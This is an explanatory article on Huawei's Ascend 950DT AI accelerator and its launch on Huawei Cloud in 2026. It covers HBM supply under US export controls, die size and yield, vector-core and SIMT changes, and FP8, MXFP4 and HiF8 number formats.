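# Huawei's Ascend 950DT AI chip and the plan to launch it on Huawei Cloud in August 2026

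## AI chips, their memory, and Huawei's position before the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950DT is a processor that Huawei, a Chinese technology company, designed to train AI models and generate their output. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), Huawei vice president Chen Lin said in June 2026 that the chip would reach Huawei Cloud, the company's rented computing service, in August, ahead of the expected fourth-quarter launch. Huawei Cloud opened a paid Ascend 950 computing service to customers in China on September 30 and to customers abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

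An AI chip's usefulness depends almost as much on its memory as on its computing power, and for years Huawei has had trouble getting enough of either.

### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for matrix multiplication. A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set by training and arranged in large tables called matrices. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which the industry counts as two operations. An ordinary processor can do this too, but an accelerator has far more units dedicated to it.

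Huawei's first accelerator for data centers, the Ascend 910 of 2019, shows how a chip's headline speed is calculated. It has 32 cores with 4,096 multiply-and-add units each, running at a billion cycles per second, according to TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and analyzes them. Counting each multiply-and-add as two operations gives about 260 trillion operations per second (32 × 4,096 × 2 × 10⁹). The chip's rated peak is 256 TFLOPS, or trillion floating-point operations per second, in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. A thousand TFLOPS make one PFLOPS, and a thousand PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. Any such figure applies only to a particular number format. With eight-bit whole numbers (INT8), the 910 does twice as many operations per second as in FP16.

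"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a finished package with several dies inside, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out. In an accelerator package, the logic die does the arithmetic. It is next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consist of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled on top of one another to fit a lot of capacity into a small footprint. Logic and memory both sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no working circuits of its own. Thousands of short parallel connections run through the interposer, and together they move far more data per second than the wiring of a circuit board can.

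The interposer also lets designers place several logic dies side by side. They need to do this to get more computing power because manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 mm². Blackwell, a recent generation of chips from the American market leader Nvidia, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks.

### Why memory can set the speed

A chip's arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have arrived from memory. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025 and the baseline for judging the 950DT, offers up to 800 TFLOPS in FP16, 128 GB of HBM and 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. At those rates, it can do 250 operations for every byte it reads from memory, or 500 for every two-byte FP16 weight. One token (a word or a piece of a word) needs only two operations per weight, so the chip has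 to process about 250 tokens for every pass through the weights before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed.

This is easy in prefill, the first stage of running a language model, when the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together. With a 4,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight 4,000 times.

Decode is the stage in which the model produces its answer, one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. If a model filled all 128 GB of the 910C's memory and used every weight for every token, reading the weights once would take 40 milliseconds, limiting a single user to 25 tokens per second. Making the chip's arithmetic ten times faster without changing its memory would not raise that limit.

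Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, so that a single pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. The gain is limited because each conversation has its own key-value (KV) cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens, which the chip has to read separately. Larger batches also make every user wait longer for the next token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this trade-off on Huawei's 910-series hardware with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open model. Each chip handled 6,688 tokens per second in prefill. In decode it produced 1,943 per second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds for each token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds, which required smaller batches.

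Training is less clear-cut. Zuo and colleagues describe it as typically limited by arithmetic. Eric Xu (2025), speaking as one of Huawei's rotating chairmen in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, said that both training and decode need high bandwidth to memory and between chips. The 950DT is Huawei's chip for training and decode.

### Process nodes and yield

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, and it determines how many transistors fit in a given area. Names such as "7 nm" once described a length on the chip but are now mostly labels, with smaller numbers for denser processes. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best mass-production process, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process for Nvidia's Rubin generation.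 American export controls restrict sales to China of the advanced lithography machines that print such fine patterns, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

A designer who has to use a less dense process can make the die bigger, but then fewer dies work. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that come out usable. It falls with area because one bad spot can ruin a die, and a larger die is likelier to contain one. If defects occur at random with an average density D, the chance that a die of area A escapes all of them is e^(−DA). Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 0.2 defects per square centimeter. A die of 665 mm², roughly the size of each of the two logic dies in the 910C, would then come out clean 26 percent of the time, and a die half as large 51 percent of the time. Halving the die would nearly double the clean silicon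 from each wafer. (Manufacturers win some of this back by switching off faulty cores and selling what remains.)

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, found that SMIC's yields on 7 nm-class processes were poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large. SMIC devoted only a small share of its capacity to Ascend chips, since phone processors are smaller and were more profitable.

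### From the Ascend 910 to the 910C

Huawei's original Ascend 910 came within 20 percent of Nvidia's A100 in peak arithmetic. TSMC made its 456 mm² logic die on a 7 nm process, and Huawei paired it with 32 GB of HBM running at about 1.2 TB/s. TechInsights reports that when both companies trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on 512 chips, Huawei's cluster reached about 90 percent of the A100's score, though Huawei published few other benchmarks.

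US sanctions then stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Huawei could no longer supply systems with the 910, although customers could still rent the chip through Huawei Cloud. The sanctions also kept Huawei from producing improved designs. Its revenue fell sharply in 2021.

For some time, reports disagreed about who made the next chip, the 910B. They first named SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. In October 2024, people familiar with a TechInsights teardown said the firm had opened a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei responded that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware, but Xu mentioned the chip by name in his speech eleven months later.

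Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They add that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. In the later study of Ascend production, Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies from this source and say the stock kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

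The 910C puts two identical logic dies into one package with eight stacks of HBM. This gives it roughly the same FP16 performance as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Its links to other chips carry 784 GB/s. It does not natively support FP8, a family of eight-bit floating-point formats that need half the memory and data traffic of 16-bit numbers. Zuo and colleagues instead converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, which the chip does support, and report accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. Their efficiency figures imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, nearly twice the FP16 rate.

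### The controls on memory, and the teardown

On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department put export controls on HBM and gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). The rule covers stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter. It can also apply to stacks made outside the United States, according to *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington. This matters because the main suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean. The government said it imposed the controls because AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth.

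The limit is low enough that even old memory exceeds it. Each of the 910C's eight memory stacks delivers about 400 GB/s, so a stack would need an area of at least 200 mm² to stay within the limit, roughly twice its actual area.

The weeks before the deadline gave Chinese buyers a last chance to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month, out of its total of 11.4 million. With other suppliers' deliveries, China had 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. More arrived afterward because the ban covered loose stacks but not finished packages below a certain computing power. In April 2025 they described a supply chain that mounted Samsung memory beside a cheap 16 nm logic die, probably with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. By September they believed this route had closed. All these numbers are estimates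 from one firm, SemiAnalysis, which openly argues for tighter controls.

Physical evidence shows that Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was built at least partly from foreign stockpiles. In October 2025, TechInsights disclosed that it had taken apart multiple samples of the 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and older-generation HBM from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples are too few to show how many other 910Cs used dies from SMIC, and the SemiAnalysis totals include dies from both TSMC and SMIC.

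### Why Huawei links so many chips

Xu said in his speech that Huawei decided to concentrate on combining chips because it has no access to advanced process nodes. China Daily quotes him as conceding that a single Huawei chip "still lags behind Nvidia’s" because Huawei cannot have its chips made at TSMC.

Adding chips helps only if data can move between them quickly. A large model does not fit into one accelerator, so operators spread its weights over many, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. This exchange is especially demanding for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. Each token uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, in a handful of sub-networks called experts, and the experts a token needs may sit on any chip in the group. In conventional clusters, the links inside a server are much faster than those between servers, so many operators keep the parts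 of a model that exchange the most data within one server.

In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips so they work as one machine. Huawei calls such a system a SuperPoD, also translated as "supernode". Huawei Cloud rents out the system as CloudMatrix384. The cloud version was running by June 2025, and Huawei first showed the system publicly that July at a conference in Shanghai, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System*.

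The machine fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers with eight accelerators each, and the other four hold only switches. Huawei's own protocol, UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), connects all the accelerators and 192 ordinary processors. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Because the difference is so small, they could spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, with one expert on each.

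Patel and colleagues compared the system with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei uses about five times as many chips, each a third as fast. Together they deliver 300 PFLOPS in BF16, another 16-bit format, almost double Nvidia's figure. Huawei's system also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It draws 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per operation, which the analysts consider tolerable in a country that has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. Connecting so many racks takes 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

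It is harder to tell whether customers get this performance in practice. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second per chip in decode, slightly more than the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for its own service on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. But Zuo's figure comes from a benchmark and DeepSeek's from live traffic, and Zuo's team works for Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow. Epoch AI thinks that Ascend chips generally fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because CANN, Huawei's software for programming them, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Customers still bought the system. Xu counted more than 300 SuperPoDs at over 20 customers in September 2025, and a year later Huawei put the number above 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

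Linking chips lets Huawei do without a better manufacturing process, but it uses more of everything else. A full 384-chip system contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's rack has 576 stacks. Huawei was therefore using more than five times as many stacks, though older ones, to get less than twice the arithmetic performance, and it was about to run out of HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign supply of HBM to be gone by the end of the year. They thought CXMT, the country's main memory maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is less than half the number they expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

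## September 2025: Huawei publishes the design and a fourth-quarter 2026 date

Xu presented the Ascend 950 on September 18, 2025, at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai. Huawei had never made its Ascend roadmap public before, according to Zhang's Chinese news report on the speech, *华为全联接大会*. Xu announced two chips that use the same processor silicon with different memory. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, would be available in the first quarter of 2026. The Ascend 950DT, for decode and training, would follow in the fourth quarter, a year before the next generation, the Ascend 960.

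Xu promised that the 950DT would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4, a four-bit format. Its memory would hold 144 GB and transfer data at 4 TB/s. Its links to other chips would carry a total of 2 TB/s (1 TB/s in each direction), about 2.5 times as much as the 910C's.

Huawei later released a more detailed white paper, which Lockwood summarizes in *Ascend 910*. The table compares the fastest version of each 950 chip with the 910C.

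| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP16 | up to 800 TFLOPS | 486 TFLOPS | 547 TFLOPS |
| Peak in FP8 | no native support | 919 TFLOPS | 1,034 TFLOPS |
| Peak in MXFP4 | no native support | 1,784 TFLOPS | 2,007 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 784 GB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

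In FP16, the 950DT is about a third slower than the 910C. It is faster only when a model can use the shorter formats. Xu said that all the new chips would have double the memory bandwidth of their predecessors, but the 950DT has only 25 percent more than the 910C, and the 950PR has half as much as the 910C. The 950DT's main improvement over the 910C is in the links between chips.

Some 950DTs fall short of the announced figures. The white paper lists versions with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores and 144 or 96 GB of memory, all with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E server, which has eight 950DTs, at 6.43 PFLOPS in FP8, with 768 GB of memory. That is 804 TFLOPS and 96 GB per chip, a fifth less FP8 performance and a third less memory than Xu announced, so these are evidently the 28-core version.

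Huawei met the first of its two dates. The Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a 28-core 950PR, went on sale on March 20, 2026, according to Lockwood, although with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined*, a slide presentation from April 2026, still put the 950DT in the fourth quarter.

### More work for the vector cores

An Ascend chip has two kinds of computing core. Matrix cores, which Huawei calls Cube cores, do the large multiplications. Vector cores do nearly everything else, such as adding two lists of numbers or computing the exponentials in softmax, the step of a language model that turns raw scores into proportions. Vector cores are more flexible but have a much lower peak speed, and *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of the 910 family, describes them as more affected by the limits of the memory system. If the vector cores fall behind, the matrix cores have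 to wait.

The first change Xu announced was to devote more of the chip's computing power to vector work. Huawei's slides show the matrix units' share of its processors shrinking from 90 to 70 to 50 percent as the design evolves. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up attention on Ascend chips, gives per-die counts that add up to 48 matrix cores and 96 vector cores for the two-die 910C. The largest 950DT has 36 matrix cores and 72 vector cores, the same ratio, so the difference must lie mostly inside the vector cores.

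One such difference is where the cores keep intermediate results. On the 910 generation, every vector instruction reads its inputs from a small on-chip memory called the Unified Buffer and writes its result back there. A program that multiplies a list of numbers by a constant, adds another constant and takes the exponential therefore has to read from the buffer three times and write to it three times. The 950's vector cores have registers, tiny stores next to the arithmetic units, so the same program can load the numbers once, do all three operations and write back only the final result. The new cores can also issue two instructions at a time, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on generating Ascend software automatically. With less traffic to the buffer, a core's performance is limited mainly by how fast it can issue instructions.

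Huawei also shortened the path between the two kinds of core. On the 910C, a matrix core sends its results to a vector core through the HBM or the large shared cache in front of it. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a manual for the new core design, describes a direct connection from the matrix core's output buffer to the vector core's Unified Buffer. This suits attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, because attention runs a matrix multiplication on the matrix core, then softmax on the vector core, then another matrix multiplication on the matrix core.

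### SIMD and SIMT

SIMD stands for "single instruction, multiple data". One instruction applies the same operation to a row of numbers. On the 950, the row is 256 bytes long, enough for 64 numbers of 32 bits each. SIMD is very efficient when the numbers are adjacent in memory and all need the same operation.

Some programs, however, learn which memory addresses they need only while running. A recommendation system may need to look up a few hundred products scattered across a table of millions, and a mixture-of-experts model has to pick the best few experts for each token and then sort the tokens by expert. Graphics processors handle this with hardware-managed caches, which fetch whatever data the program requests. *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026), a paper on searching very large databases with Ascend chips, explains that existing graphics-processor code for this task could not be ported directly, because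 an Ascend programmer had to copy data into the on-chip buffers and arrange it there by hand.

SIMT, "single instruction, multiple threads", addresses this problem. The programmer writes instructions for handling one item, and the hardware runs many copies, called threads, each with its own addresses. A vector core on the 950 can run up to 2,048 threads in groups of 32. Each thread can read main memory directly through a cache. Nvidia's CUDA works in the same general way, so programmers used to Nvidia's chips will find the style familiar.

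The 950 combines the two modes, and Huawei's *SIMD and SIMT Programming* shows how with a short program that collects scattered numbers and adds a constant to each:

1. In SIMT mode, each thread reads one position from a list, checks that the position is valid, fetches the number stored there and puts it into the Unified Buffer.
2. The numbers now lie side by side. In SIMD mode, the core loads them into a register 64 at a time, adds the constant to all 64 with one instruction and writes them back to the buffer.
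3. The program copies the finished list to main memory.

SIMT does not raise the chip's peak speed, because both modes use the same arithmetic units and a vector core can run only one mode at a time. The SIMT cache also takes up between 32 and 128 KB of the 256 KB Unified Buffer. A core running all 2,048 threads has only 16 registers per thread, compared with 127 when it runs 256 threads or fewer. *CANNBot-CAKE* therefore recommends SIMT only when a program's accesses are both unpredictable and scattered. SIMD can usually handle a program that scans a continuous block and skips some items. Even in a mixed program, moving data between the two stages can cancel out the gain from SIMT.

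### Smaller memory accesses

Third, Xu said the smallest amount of data that the chip fetches from memory at once would shrink from 512 bytes to 128. Huawei's manual confirms that SIMT programs access external memory in units of 128 bytes.

This helps recommendation systems, for example, which describe each user and product by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and keep these lists in huge tables. An embedding of 64 numbers in FP16 takes 128 bytes. If the chip has to fetch 512 bytes to get it, three quarters of what it reads is usually useless, and a memory that delivers 4 TB/s supplies at most 1 TB/s of wanted data. With 128-byte accesses, the whole 4 TB/s can be useful if each embedding starts on a 128-byte boundary. For a single four-byte number, even a 128-byte access wastes 97 percent of the data it reads, but it moves a quarter as much data as a 512-byte access.

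This change doesn't help with reading a model's weights, because they are stored in long continuous blocks and the chip uses everything it reads either way. So the benefit will be largest for the 950PR, which Huawei designed partly for recommendation and which has the slower memory.

### What opening CANN adds

CANN, Huawei's programming software, includes a compiler, tools for writing new operations and libraries of ready-made ones. In the same speech, Xu repeated an August 2025 commitment to make most of CANN open source by the end of that year. Huawei would open only the interfaces to the compiler and the virtual instruction set, an intermediate code that the compiler translates for a particular chip. The deadline applied to the software for the 910B and 910C, and Huawei would coordinate the open-source release of later versions with the launch of the chips they support. Xu explained that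 the company intends to make its money from AI hardware.

With access to the source code, a programmer can see how a slow library operation works and rewrite it. Open interfaces should also let outsiders build their own programming languages for Ascend chips. But programmers will still depend on Huawei to fix faults in the compiler itself.

The software still needs a lot of work. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks the software could improve if Chinese AI companies run more of their work on Ascend, because they would expose CANN's weak points and might share their fixes, which is easier when the code is open.

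AI agents now do some of the work too. Getting correct code for the new chips has become fairly easy, but getting close to their rated speed remains hard. *CANNBot-CAKE* describes a system of agents that writes and tests operations for Ascend chips. Its October 2026 results on CANN-Bench, Huawei's benchmark for this task, covered 53 operations on the 950PR. The code passed all 1,060 standard tests and 98 percent of 4,240 hidden ones. It averaged 79 out of 100 points on the standard set, which means it earned about 29 of the 50 points awarded for performance. In a separate trial on older Ascend chips, the agents nearly halved the running time of one operation over 19 rounds, but the operation still took on average 12.6 times as long as the hardware's theoretical minimum.

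### Why one die became two chips

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth shows why Huawei would sell the same silicon with two kinds of memory. At the announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the 950DT can do 250 operations for each byte it reads (10¹⁵ ÷ 4 × 10¹²). The 950PR can do 625 (10¹⁵ ÷ 1.6 × 10¹²), or 574 at the white paper's more exact 919 TFLOPS.

A model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 uses one byte per weight, so its weights fill 70 GB and fit on either chip. This example assumes that the model uses every weight for every token, that the chips reach their rated speeds, and that the KV cache is small enough to ignore.

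When decoding for a single user, the chip reads all 70 GB for each token. This takes 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT, which limits it to about 57 tokens per second, and 44 milliseconds on the 950PR, which limits it to about 23. The arithmetic for one token, 140 billion operations, takes only 0.14 milliseconds.

Processing a 4,000-token prompt with the same model takes 560 trillion operations, not counting attention, or 0.56 seconds on either chip at 1 PFLOPS. Each chip can read the weights while it calculates, which takes only 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT and 44 on the other chip. The 950DT's faster memory therefore makes decode 2.5 times as fast but doesn't speed up prefill.

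In theory, serving many users together narrows the gap. At two operations per weight, arithmetic becomes the limit at 125 users per batch on the 950DT and at about 313 on the 950PR. Above about 313 users, the two chips would be equally fast. The KV cache makes this hard to achieve in practice. After loading the weights, the 950PR has 58 GB left, less than 0.2 GB for each of 313 users. If either chip's memory were full and all of it had to be read for each token, one step would take 36 milliseconds on the 950DT and 80 on the 950PR.

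Xu presented the split as a way for customers to save money. The 950PR's cheaper memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, would lower the cost of prefill, and the 950DT would have the faster HiZQ 2.0. He added that agents and longer prompts were making prefill more demanding. Epoch AI puts more weight on supply. It believes Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the work that benefits most from it, and that the 950DT came later because Chinese HBM production was still tiny at the start of 2026. This is an inference from the specifications and the timing, but the arithmetic supports it, because a prefill chip would leave most of the speed of faster memory unused.

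An operator who uses both chips to serve a model has to send each conversation's KV cache from the 950PR to the 950DT after prefill. The operator also has to guess the right mix of chips, since long prompts with short answers need more 950PRs, while short prompts with long answers need more 950DTs.

### A smaller die on a Chinese process

Xu spoke of a single "Ascend 950 Die", but the white paper lists four dies besides the memory, two for computing and two for input and output. Epoch AI estimates that the computing dies are about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² each for the two in the 910C. The total computing area is therefore about 40 percent smaller, which helps explain why the 950DT is slower than the 910C in FP16.

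Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since the 950 has to rely much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Huawei has not confirmed this.

At the same illustrative defect density as before, 0.2 per square centimeter, 45 percent of 400 mm² dies would have no defects, up from 26 percent of 665 mm² dies. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 177 of the smaller dies or 106 of the larger ones, ignoring losses at the edge. It would therefore yield roughly 79 defect-free dies instead of 28, enough for 39 chips instead of 14. Each chip does less arithmetic, but the wafer would still yield nearly twice as much FP16 computing power. The real gain may be smaller, because a newer process may have more defects and the input and output dies need separate wafers. On the other hand, Huawei can use dies with faulty cores in the versions with 32 and 28 matrix cores.

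According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the computing dies on its N+3 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, which is independent evidence that the process works. TechInsights describes N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. SemiAnalysis also took a Kirin 9030 apart and calls N+3 the most advanced process in China. Neither teardown shows what is inside an Ascend 950, and success with a phone processor does not guarantee good yields on a much larger AI chip.

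Smaller dies also do not reduce the memory needed. The full 950DT has 263 GB of HBM per PFLOPS of FP16 arithmetic, compared with 160 GB for the 910C, so customers who stay with 16-bit formats will need more HBM, Huawei's scarcest component, to get the same computing power.

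## What native FP8 support means

Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, and four bits only 16. The 950DT's headline speeds apply to numbers this short, so they matter only if a model still works well after such coarse rounding.

### How eight bits hold a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits hold the digits after a leading 1. Except for the very smallest numbers, the value is

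(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa ÷ 2^m)

where m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible. Extra exponent bits widen the range, while extra mantissa bits put the available values closer together.

Eight bits leave little room for range or precision, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two layouts. E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7, and its positive values run from about 0.002 to 448. E5M2 has five exponent bits, two mantissa bits and a bias of 15, and its positive values run from about 0.000015 to 57,344.

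Take the number 0.35, which is 1.4 × 2⁻²:

- In E4M3 the exponent field is −2 + 7 = 5, or 0101 in binary. Three mantissa bits allow 1.375 or 1.5, and 1.375 is closer to 1.4. The byte is 0 0101 011, which stands for 1.375 × 2⁻² = 0.34375, an error of 1.8 percent.
- In E5M2 the exponent field is −2 + 15 = 13, or 01101. Two mantissa bits allow only 1.25 or 1.5, and 1.5 is closer. The byte is 0 01101 10, which stands for 0.375, an error of 7.1 percent.

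Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer). They recommend E5M2 for gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight, because gradients vary much more in size. They tested the formats by rounding numbers to FP8 values on ordinary hardware. Three quarters of the way through training, a 175-billion-parameter language model had a perplexity of 6.68 in FP8, compared with 6.65 in BF16. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

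### Native arithmetic and conversion

A chip supports FP8 natively if its circuits multiply eight-bit floating-point numbers directly. Other chips can still store a model in FP8 to halve its memory use, but they have to convert the numbers to a wider format before multiplying them, so they run at the speed of that format.

The conversion also takes time. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ascend 910B handles eight-bit weights with sixteen-bit activations. The vector cores read the weights from HBM, convert them to BF16 and write them back, and the matrix cores then read the converted weights. This moves five bytes per weight (one read, two written, two read again), compared with two for a model stored in BF16. Unless the chip's cache absorbs some of this traffic, storing the weights in eight bits saves space but makes the memory bottleneck worse.

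Even a chip with FP8 circuits can lose the speed gain to format conversion. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that FP8 made a model's matrix multiplications 1.55 times as fast on AMD's MI300A, but the whole layer ran 14 percent slower than in FP16 because separate programs converted the activations. FP8 was faster overall once the conversion was merged into a neighboring step. The 950's direct path from matrix cores to vector cores should make this merging easier.

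The 910C has one fast eight-bit format, INT8, and its peak speed in that format is higher than the 950DT's in FP8. But INT8 values are evenly spaced. If one number in a group is much larger than the rest, the steps between values must be wide enough to reach it, and the small numbers lose most of their detail. Floating-point values are closer together near zero, so FP8 preserves more of that detail.

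How much this matters depends on the model. Micikevicius and colleagues converted BERT Base, an older language model, without retraining it. Its score on a question-answering test fell from 88.2 to 76.9 in INT8 but only to 88.1 in E4M3. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports nine scores for an INT8 version of Huawei's one-billion-parameter openPangu model. Seven moved by less than two points, but the score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 44.0 to 37.1. Larger models often lose almost nothing in INT8. An operator can therefore serve many models well in INT8, but has to convert and check each one. FP8 matters more in training, where gradients need the wider range.

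### Blocks that share a scale: MXFP8 and MXFP4

FP8 also has a narrow range, so software usually multiplies the numbers by a scale factor before rounding, to bring the largest of them close to the format's limit, and divides the result by the same factor afterward. If a whole matrix shares one factor, a single outlier can cause thousands of small numbers to round to zero.

The microscaling (MX) formats, an industry standard, limit the loss of accuracy by giving every block of 32 numbers its own scale. The scale is a power of two and takes eight bits, or a quarter of a bit per number. MXFP8 therefore uses 8.25 bits per number and MXFP4 uses 4.25. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, so the hardware needs no extra multiplier to apply the scale.

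In MXFP4, each number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Its possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, times a scale shared by its block. How 0.35 is rounded depends on the largest number in the block. If 0.35 is the largest, the scale can be 1/16, and 0.35 rounds to 6 × 1/16 = 0.375. If the largest is 6, the scale has to be 1 and 0.35 rounds to 0.5. If the largest is 24, the scale is 4 and 0.35 rounds to zero.

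A chip can have FP8 circuits and still lack support for MXFP8, which uses a separate scale for each block of 32 numbers. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell generation has an instruction that takes these scales, but the Hopper generation, including the H100, does not. Xu listed FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4 separately for the Ascend 950.

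Results from Nvidia's Blackwell chips give an idea of how useful native MXFP8 is in training. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes small language models trained on Blackwell with MXFP8 from the start. At 1.7 billion parameters, throughput was 1.36 times that of BF16, and across five model sizes the loss (the model's prediction error) rose by no more than 0.004. FP8 sped up operations that make up 72 percent of the computation, so even doubling their speed would have made the whole run only 1.56 times as fast.

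MXFP4 loses much more accuracy. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss is so large when both weights and activations have four bits that developers use MXFP4 only for weights. The weights then take up less memory, which speeds up decoding, but the chip multiplies in a wider format, so an operator who uses the 950DT this way doesn't get the advertised 2 PFLOPS.

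### HiF8, Huawei's own eight-bit format

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, started work on its own short formats in 2021. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*, presented the eight-bit result, HiF8, which they designed to replace both E4M3 and E5M2. An extra field of two to four bits states how long the exponent is. Numbers near 1 need only a short exponent, which leaves more room for the mantissa:

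- From 1/8 up to 16, the mantissa has three bits.
- From 1/128 to 1/8 and from 16 to 256, it has two.
- Farther out, up to 32,768 and down to 2⁻¹⁵, it has one.
- Below that, HiF8 has only powers of two, down to 2⁻²².

| | FP16 | E4M3 | E5M2 | HiF8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantissa bits | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Largest number | 65,504 | 448 | 57,344 | 32,768 |
| Smallest positive number | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻²² |
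| 0.35 becomes | 0.3501 | 0.34375 | 0.375 | 0.34375 |
| 600 becomes | 600 | 448 (its limit) | 640 | 512 |

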